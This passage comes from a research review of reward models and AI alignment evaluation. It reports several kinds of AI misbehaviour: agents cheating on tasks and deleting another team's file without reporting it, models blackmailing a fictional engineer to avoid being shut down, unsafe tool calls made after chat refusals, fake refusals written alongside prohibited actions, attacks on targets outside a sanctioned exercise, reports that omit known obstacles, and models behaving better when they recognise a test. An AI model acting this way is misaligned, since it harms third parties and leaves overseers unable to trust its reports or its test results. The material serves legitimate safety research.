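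The fairest comparison of two policies trained with different rewards would use only the propositions on which both hold a belief. Otherwise, a policy that learned new facts from its reward would also have more chances to lie.

### Later models

The chat models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies have mostly found weak links between capability and how safely models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Safety on this test had a correlation of about 0.10 with scores from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which are based on public votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near the top on LMArena but was among the least safe models. Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high LMArena score and was much safer than most models ranked above it.

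Votes are an imperfect measure of capability, which would weaken the correlation somewhat. But if it is even roughly right, it supplies the figure missing from the earlier best-of-16 calculation for RewardBench 2. That benchmark's correlation with safe conduct could then be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.58, so a high score would tell a developer almost nothing about it. (The 0.10 comes from finished models by many companies. Policies trained from one starting model might behave differently.)

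*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited safety tests for AI agents on 18 models, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to measure capability. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was only 0.22. The first principal component explained 48.7% of the variation, compared with 70.8% in Ren and colleagues' capability table. Two of the safety measures had the same sign as capability on this component, while AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, had the opposite sign. The paper does not infer an underlying safety factor from this pattern, partly because it changes when Meta's models are left out.

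An earlier, smaller set of models seemed to show a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot risks in records of what agents did. The trade-off disappeared with all 18 models, which is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from five or six. If scores on different safety tests are this weakly related, a reward model that improves one may not improve the others.

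The UK government's AI Security Institute defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is forbidden or outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The rates for the three OpenAI models are too close to rank with that many runs. According to CyberScoop, the cheating rate was unrelated to capability, and researchers suspect that training and alignment methods are responsible.

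### Cheating among the leading models of late 2026

The range is far wider in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

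| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these are recent models from major developers, yet the worst cheated in more than half of its runs and the best in fewer than 1%. Differences that large can't be chance, but the small ones mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

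It is harder to say how much of the range reflects the models' values. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The later models may have had better training against cheating. They may also have had less reason to cheat because they could finish more of the tasks properly. Deleting another team's file could also be due to carelessness. Running each scenario again without the shortcut would help show which models could have done the job honestly.

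A capable model may also recognise that it is taking a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative, and they concern only one task. On peralice's wider set of tasks, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, but the two tied on Gray Swan's set.

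If the effect is real, capability can affect results even on a test that doesn't measure knowledge. A reward model that only made a policy better at noticing evaluations would lower the policy's measured cheating rate, and adjusting for its math and science scores wouldn't reveal why.

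## Tests of the values in a reward model

MASK and the cheating tests examine finished policies. Researchers can also look for values in the reward model itself, since two reward models that are equally good at spotting correct answers may still favour different conduct. Of the three research groups that have tried this, one looked for the values of a culture, another for those of a single user, and the third for values inherited from the language model that the reward model was built from.

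### A cultural benchmark and 17 policies

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts in ten languages. As in most of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Descriptions of customs and beliefs |
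| Values | 2,496 | The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms |
| Safety | 2,000 | Existing collections of toxic text |

For the knowledge and values prompts, strong language models wrote the right answers using notes on the relevant culture, and other models wrote the wrong answers using notes on a different culture. For a question about China, for instance, the wrong answer might be based on notes about Mexico.

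To test whether the benchmark predicts how well trained policies perform, Zhang and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, which Malik and colleagues had also used, with each of 17 reward models. The training prompts were in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They then tested the policies on BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different countries, and OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions in several languages. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer.

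The policies' ratings were more strongly correlated with scores on CARB than with scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench. A straight line based on the benchmark score accounted for over 60% of the variation in the ratings for CARB (r² above 0.6), but less than 10% for M-RewardBench (r² below 0.1).

One reward model exaggerates this contrast. It scored 31% on M-RewardBench, where guessing earns 50%, but 66% on CARB, and its policy came fourth of 17 on BLEnD. Two rows in the published results share its name but have quite different scores, so there may be a mistake. Without this model, M-RewardBench's r² rises to about 0.35 for BLEnD and 0.23 for OMGEval, while CARB's stays at about two thirds for both. CARB is still the better predictor, but M-RewardBench is more useful than it first appears.

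The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models and four policies. CARB's rank correlation with the results ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, depending on the policy and the test. M-RewardBench's ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

### Knowing a culture's values

Much of what CARB predicts is the policies' knowledge. The instructions given to GPT-4o for rating the policies' answers put accuracy first, and Zhang and colleagues call their tests of the policies "knowledge-centric". People checked the benchmark's wrong answers by asking whether they were factually incorrect. The benchmark and the outcome both depend on recognising an accurate answer, as with RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 scores.

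One of the knowledge prompts asks, in Chinese, which beliefs about China are true. The right answer describes a society that values family ties and the interests of the group. A reward model can score this answer highest because it has learned what people say about China, and the policy may learn to give it. That doesn't mean the policy will give more weight to family when a user in Shanghai asks whether to take a job abroad. The ETHICS benchmark had the same limitation, since it tested whether models could identify which actions people consider wrong.

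The Values domain comes closer, but each prompt still has one right answer per culture, even though the survey behind the prompts records disagreement within every country. Reward models scored lowest on this domain, and their scores varied a lot between cultures. Zhang and colleagues correlated the overall CARB score with the policies' ratings, so it isn't clear how much the Values prompts contributed to the correlation.

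Another of their experiments is more informative about what the reward models favour. They took correct answers from the knowledge domain and changed either the content, such as from collectivism to individualism, or something superficial, by removing the country's name, translating the answer or rephrasing it. The best reward models' scores moved most when the content changed, while the weaker models' scores moved more with the superficial changes. A policy trained with one of the weaker models might earn extra reward just by naming the user's country more often.

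### Pairs matched for quality

A better way to isolate a value is to compare two answers that are equally good in every other respect. *Personalized RewardBench* attempts this for individual users' preferences. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, with about five criteria per question based on what that user needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them.

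Five people then divided the answers among themselves and rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over all the questions.

| | Answer that meets the criteria | Answer that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
| Fit with the user's criteria | 4.89 | 1.46 |

The matching is good but not perfect. The answers differ by more than three points in fit and by only about 0.3 to 0.5 points on the measures of general quality, but the quality gap always favours the same answer. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the user could therefore use this gap to choose between the answers.

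In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, because ordinary reward models have never seen such information in training. A reward model would therefore have to give the same ranking to two users who asked the same question but wanted opposite things. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model tested, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and several others were close to 70%.

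According to the paper, this happens because personal criteria overlap with general good sense. In its example, a user has a problem at work, and one criterion is communication with their supervisor. The better answer suggests a well-prepared conversation, while the other focuses on technical detail. Most people with that problem would prefer the first answer.

Style may also help. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that style is not a shortcut, but it isn't far below what many of the reward models managed. (The classifier had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark. In the reward models' favour, their accuracy barely changed after another model had paraphrased all the answers.)

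When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The pairs are therefore consistent, although Gemini was judging answers it had written to those same criteria. Reward models usually became less accurate when given a user's past questions instead. Having a separate model first guess the criteria from those questions worked better.

The same two answers could provide a cleaner test if the researchers paired them with two users who want opposite things. Suppose answer 1 is better in general by an amount $q$, and suits user A but not user B by an amount $f$. A reward model that takes both into account will put answer 1 ahead by $q + f$ for A and by $q - f$ for B. Subtracting gives

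$$(q + f) - (q - f) = 2f,$$

so the difference in quality cancels out, and only the response to the user is left. A reward model that ignores the user would score zero on this test, however good its general taste.

### Six reward models and a very small policy

*Personalized RewardBench* also reports how well its scores predict the results of using a reward model. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters. A larger Qwen model judged how well the policy's answers met each user's criteria. This judge agreed with the human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs, so it is probably a reasonable measure of fit.

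The table shows the six reward models, with scores averaged over the three subjects. The policy scored 0.136 before any selection or training.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
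| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark's rank correlation with the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preference had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls its own correlation strong, but ordering six reward models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The paper also notes that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, which makes the individual figures precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six of them.

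InternLM2 1.8B accounts for most of the disagreement. It had by far the lowest benchmark score of the six reward models but produced the second-best policy, so a developer relying on the benchmark would have rejected it. Among the other five, the rank correlation for PPO is 0.9, so InternLM2 1.8B could reasonably be considered an exception.

The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Two policies ended up worse than they began, and the one trained with InternLM2 20B scored below 0.01 on two of the three subjects. This looks more like reward overoptimization than a failure to learn personal preferences. A drift penalty might have changed the order of the six.

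### Love and freedom

The cultural and personal benchmarks both use a list of right answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what reward models favour when no answer is correct.

Their method builds on exhaustive token search, developed in earlier work by Christian and others. Researchers give the reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks every possible one-token answer, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a policy writes. The earlier work tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model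 to variants of "Freedom".

To test this more widely, Christian and colleagues took ten reward models from the top 40 on RewardBench, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every question would have taken too long, so they used words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One sorts words into agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "friends" or "love"). They varied the wording to get 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

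For a question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model that gave a word like "love" a high score merely because it is common would do so for both questions.

The second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For care, the difference between the two families reversed as expected when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, it did not reverse, so the reward models may have been responding to the words more than to the values.

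The researchers describe the difference between the two families in agency and communion as medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families therefore gave top scores to more words about relationships than about personal achievement.

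### Tracing the difference to the base models

Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained part of the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the language models themselves, comparing how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to produce each word as an answer. They found the same split in both the versions trained as assistants and the versions trained only to predict text.

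They also worked out what reward would turn one model into the other. If training finds the exact optimum of the usual objective, with drift penalty $\beta$, then the reward that turns model 1 into model 2 is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. In principle, anyone can calculate this from two finished models without training anything.

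Tokens that neither model would ever write distort the ranking. Suppose one model gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and the other gives it 40%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.4. If the models give a meaningless fragment probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million, the logarithm is 6.9, so it ranks above "Freedom". The researchers fixed this by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.35 for "Freedom" and almost nothing for the fragment.

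To check the corrected measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. They then applied it to all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, Llama leaned further towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

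Preference data did not fully overwrite these leanings in an experiment by Christian and colleagues. They trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings, and measured the gap between the two during training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted.

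They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data shrank the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Anthropic's first batch of comparisons for its 2022 assistant had about 86,000 pairs.

Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from both other families even after training on 100,000 preference pairs. Two reward models by other developers showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences. Those developers had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved the model's leanings as well.

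These are the best-controlled results on where a reward model's values come from, because only the base model differed. But they cover only one pair of values, and a larger dataset that favoured neither side might not change other leanings.

### From a score to a policy

This kind of test is useful mainly because it reveals differences in values that a developer choosing among these reward models by RewardBench accuracy would have had no reason to notice. Its main weakness is that a difference in scores may have little effect on a policy trained with the reward model.

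Christian and colleagues write that the bias leads to meaningful differences in the behaviour of the resulting language models. They infer this from the highest-scoring words, since they trained no policies. Their main results are also ranks, which don't show how far apart two answers are. The distance matters because, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

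$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.01 points raises the odds by about 10%, while a lead of 0.2 points makes them more than seven times as high. "Love" would rank above "Freedom" in both cases.

One-word answers are also unusual. Someone asking whether to move away from their parents for a promotion will get several paragraphs, and the rewards for such answers may differ mostly because of clarity, length or accuracy. In the earlier work, searches for high-scoring answers of several words found similar themes, which is encouraging. But those searches look for extremes, and Shang and colleagues showed that scores for answers a policy almost never writes can have little influence on its training.

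A policy also has its own base model. Christian and colleagues cite a study by Murthy and others that tracked value trade-offs in language models through RLHF and found that differences between base models narrowed but didn't disappear. A Llama policy trained with a Gemma-based reward model might therefore combine the leanings of both.

The obvious next experiment is to train two copies of one policy, one with the Llama-based reward model and the other with the Gemma-based reward model that learned from the same preferences. The policy should come from a third model family so that neither reward model has the advantage of matching it, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between reward model and policy can ruin a training run. Researchers could then ask both policies for advice on choices between career and family, and check that they do equally well on questions with known answers.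 If their advice differed, the reward would have changed the policy's values, though neither policy would necessarily be better aligned.

### Whose values count as the improvement

A change in a reward model's values is hard to call an improvement without saying whose values the model was meant to follow. CARB's Values domain takes its standard from national surveys, while *Personalized RewardBench* uses what the user wanted. The experiments with "Love" and "Freedom" have no standard, and ranking the two equally would also be a value judgment.

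Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans, using 493 questions from opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores to percentages and measured how close they were to each group's actual responses. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order from best to worst matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education.

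This isn't evidence that the reward models favor those groups' opinions. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would produce an even split, which would look like a good match for any group whose members disagree among themselves. The consistent order is more informative because it suggests that switching to another popular reward model wouldn't represent the neglected groups much better. Elle also tried prompts that directed the reward models towards a particular group's views, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases.

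On questions designed to expose stereotypes, some of the reward models favoured the stereotyped answer, and different models favoured different stereotypes. The standard is easier to defend here because the right answer doesn't depend on what a survey majority or an individual user would prefer to hear. For example, if a story says only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from a bombing, the right answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

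Following each user's preferences also has a problem, because some users want flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made every model they tested more likely to agree inappropriately. A reward model that learned to give each user what they wanted could make this worse while scoring higher on personalisation. A benchmark could guard against this by including users who want to hear something false and marking the answer that corrects them as right.

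## Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agent tasks

Most of the reward models in these studies learned from comparisons of chat replies, and researchers mostly tested the language models trained with them in chat too. Companies now also use these language models as agents that send email, run code or move money through software tools. A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has the tools to do so, and several experiments have found that models often do.

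### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with matched chat and agent versions. In chat, the model could only write a reply. As an agent, it also had five tools for the request's field, such as one that makes wire transfers or one that changes a student's grade. A program checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data.

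The table shows how often five open models made an unsafe tool call, first on the requests they had refused in chat and then on the rest. (The last column follows from the overall rates in the paper.)

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
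| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call, so its refusals in chat did little to predict how it would use tools. Command R has the lowest rates, but it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama, so it resembles the phone agents that avoided harm by getting nothing done.

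Lack of ability is a poor explanation for some of these failures. Gemma's rate of unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat was 25% under neutral instructions and 3% when the instructions included safety reminders. Qwen's rate fell from 63% but was still 39%. Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, unsafe calls were more common when it was weaker. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

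The agent versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording may account for part of the gap. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) has a better-controlled comparison, which kept the model and the harmful requests fixed and added only a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools. Refusals fell from 58% to 3%. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models sometimes wrote what looked like a refusal while making the prohibited tool call, which a grader who read only the text would have recorded as good behaviour.

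Some harm by agents comes from a lack of ability. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks with a hazard they had to infer from the screen. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction reduced harmful actions by 16 to 81 percentage points across ten set-ups with general-purpose models, to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Without that sentence, more reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Max's rate from 91.6% to 47.3%. A reward that only improved a policy's reasoning could therefore make the policy look much better behaved in such tasks. Testing with and without the sentence helps to distinguish a policy that misses the hazard from one that notices it and carries on.

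### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that it is about to be wiped by a man named Kyle, and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models were among those that sometimes blackmailed him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations for Claude 4's bad behaviour in agent tasks. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, its training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary RLHF on chats, with no tool use. This had been enough when people mostly used the models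 for chatting. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

The evidence for a gap in training is good, because filling it improved behaviour, but the case against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that further reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's conduct, whereas faulty rewards would be expected to worsen it. But those runs used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so we can't tell from them whether Claude 4's training in coding and other skills contributed to its bad behaviour.

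Safety training that does cover agent tasks seems to last. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness. The agents kept 84% of their safety gains, though the researchers had expected the helpfulness training to undo much of them.

### Practising the test or learning the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in honeypots, which are scenarios with a tempting opportunity to do wrong. The three kinds of honeypot involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens.

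| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, an LLM judge removed every example in which the model took the bait. The researchers also tried selecting examples by their scores from the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and this worked even less well. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such a setting. Of their results, this one is the most relevant to validating a reward model. The preference model's scores were good enough to train a chat assistant,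 but in agent tasks they identified good behaviour less well than a judge given a simple instruction. A benchmark of chat replies would probably not have revealed this.

The advice data consists entirely of chats in which the user is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and Claude only gives advice. Yet 3 million tokens of it improved behaviour in the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of training on similar honeypots. So training in chat can carry over to agent tasks, and the quality of the answers seems to matter more than the format. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

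The honeypot scores alone would not have separated the last two rows. For that, Kutasov and colleagues used an automated audit that covers a much broader range of misbehaviour. Practice on similar honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such practice. (The two models differ in other ways as well, so this comparison is less informative than the experiment.)

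In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to its ordinary chat-based safety training. The requests stayed the same and didn't require the tools, but the model's behaviour in the honeypots improved slightly faster during reinforcement learning.

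These experiments do not compare rewards under controlled conditions. Most trained the model to imitate examples, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The advice data also differed from the honeypot data in several ways, including how Claude revised the answers. Anthropic wrote the constitution, produced the training data and ran the audit, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence that the improvement is general.

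The starting model may matter as much as the later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. A reward might teach one starting model a general lesson and another something narrower, so a new reward is worth trying on more than one.

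### When the model recognises the test

Even a test unlike the training data may give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better as a result. Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to do this in peralice's experiment. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness".

The effect can produce an apparent improvement from nothing. Suppose a policy recognises a share $a$ of its tests, misbehaves at a rate $t$ when it does and at a rate $u$ when it takes the situation as real. The measured rate is

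$$m = a\,t + (1-a)\,u.$$

Suppose a policy misbehaves in $t = 2\%$ of the tests it recognises as tests and in $u = 20\%$ of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 10% of its tests, it will misbehave in 18.2% of them overall. If training raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 9.2%, but the policy would still misbehave in 20% of the situations it takes to be real.

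Models will probably get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, because noticing that a company's emails are too convenient, or that a simulated website responds oddly, takes the same skill as spotting a bug. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that more capable models also appear more aware of their situation, and that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They use "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. Training may also encourage such reasoning. OpenAI (2026) reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it increased slightly during training, though the amount varied by dataset.

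GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested. When OpenAI had both models continue earlier coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. On tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, so voiced suspicion can't explain its lead, though unvoiced suspicion might explain some of it.

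Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates of evaluation awareness in its own scenarios. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%, although longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to mention a suspicion. Given these rates and only three days of testing, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

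OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. In the formula above, $u$ does rise if $a$ rises while $m$ stays constant, provided that the model behaves better when it recognises a test and $t$ does not change.

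Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, its score would overstate the danger. The institute has not yet established how much this affected Astra's actions.

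### Choosing tests for a new reward

To check whether a new reward improved behaviour beyond chat, researchers could give matched requests like those of Gupta and colleagues to two policies that differ only in the reward used to train them. If the new reward cut harmful chat replies from 20% to 10% but unsafe tool calls only from 20% to 19%, the improvement would be real but mostly confined to chat. The researchers would also need to check that both policies used tools about equally often on harmless requests, and that a similar share of their outputs suggested the request might be a test.

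Changing the format isn't enough if the situation stays the same. The honeypots Anthropic used for practice were agent scenarios, like the test, but the gain didn't extend to the wider audit. It helps to write some tests after training ends, as OpenAI did for two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. One of these put obstacles such as "access denied" errors in the model's way. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

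The grader should be independent of the reward model, as with win rates. In agent tasks, a program can often check what happened, such as whether a payment went through, without relying on the policy's report.

An outside group may also test situations that the developer did not think of. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. The AI Security Institute's challenges were similar, but internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it went after such targets in 2 of 500 runs. A comparison of two rewards would benefit from using both sets of instructions, since the less explicit set tests whether a policy works out the limits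 for itself and the more explicit set tests whether it respects limits it has been told about.

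## OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment, 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a reinforcement learning experiment that is much closer to a controlled comparison of rewards than Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained several copies of one model with the same amount of computation, including two that differed only in their reward, and ran dozens of tests of the copies' conduct.

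OpenAI was looking for the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated settings. The idea was that good habits might spread in the same way.

### Fifteen traits

The reward encouraged fifteen traits, which the researchers drew from recurring concerns in the alignment literature.

| Trait | What the reward encourages |
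|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claiming no more than the evidence supports |
| Metacognitive transparency | Showing assumptions, doubts and corrections |
| Corrigibility | Accepting correction or shutdown, and preserving oversight |
| Downside-aware planning | Spotting hazards early and acting in reversible steps |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protecting the weaker party |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Open criteria and a shared say, not prestige or dominance |
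| Universalizable fairness | Standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places |
| Human-protective helpfulness | Solving the task without coercing or degrading people |
| Option-preserving patience | Weighing delayed effects and keeping options open |
| Constraint-honest pragmatism | Reaching the goal without quietly breaking the rules |
| Situational attunement | Reading the user's situation and giving help they can use now |
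| De-escalatory firmness | Handling conflict calmly, without giving in |
| Dense usefulness | Fitting a lot of practical value into a tight space |
| Bounded initiative | Moving an unclear task forward in steps others can review |
| Controlled exploration | Generating distinct options, then settling on one |

At least three of these traits (situational attunement, dense usefulness and controlled exploration) are mostly skills, so the reward reinforces some ability as well as good conduct. Others are open to dispute, such as anti-hierarchy governance, which is one reasonable way to run an organisation but which many people would not count as part of alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the traits aren't meant to settle which values AI should have.

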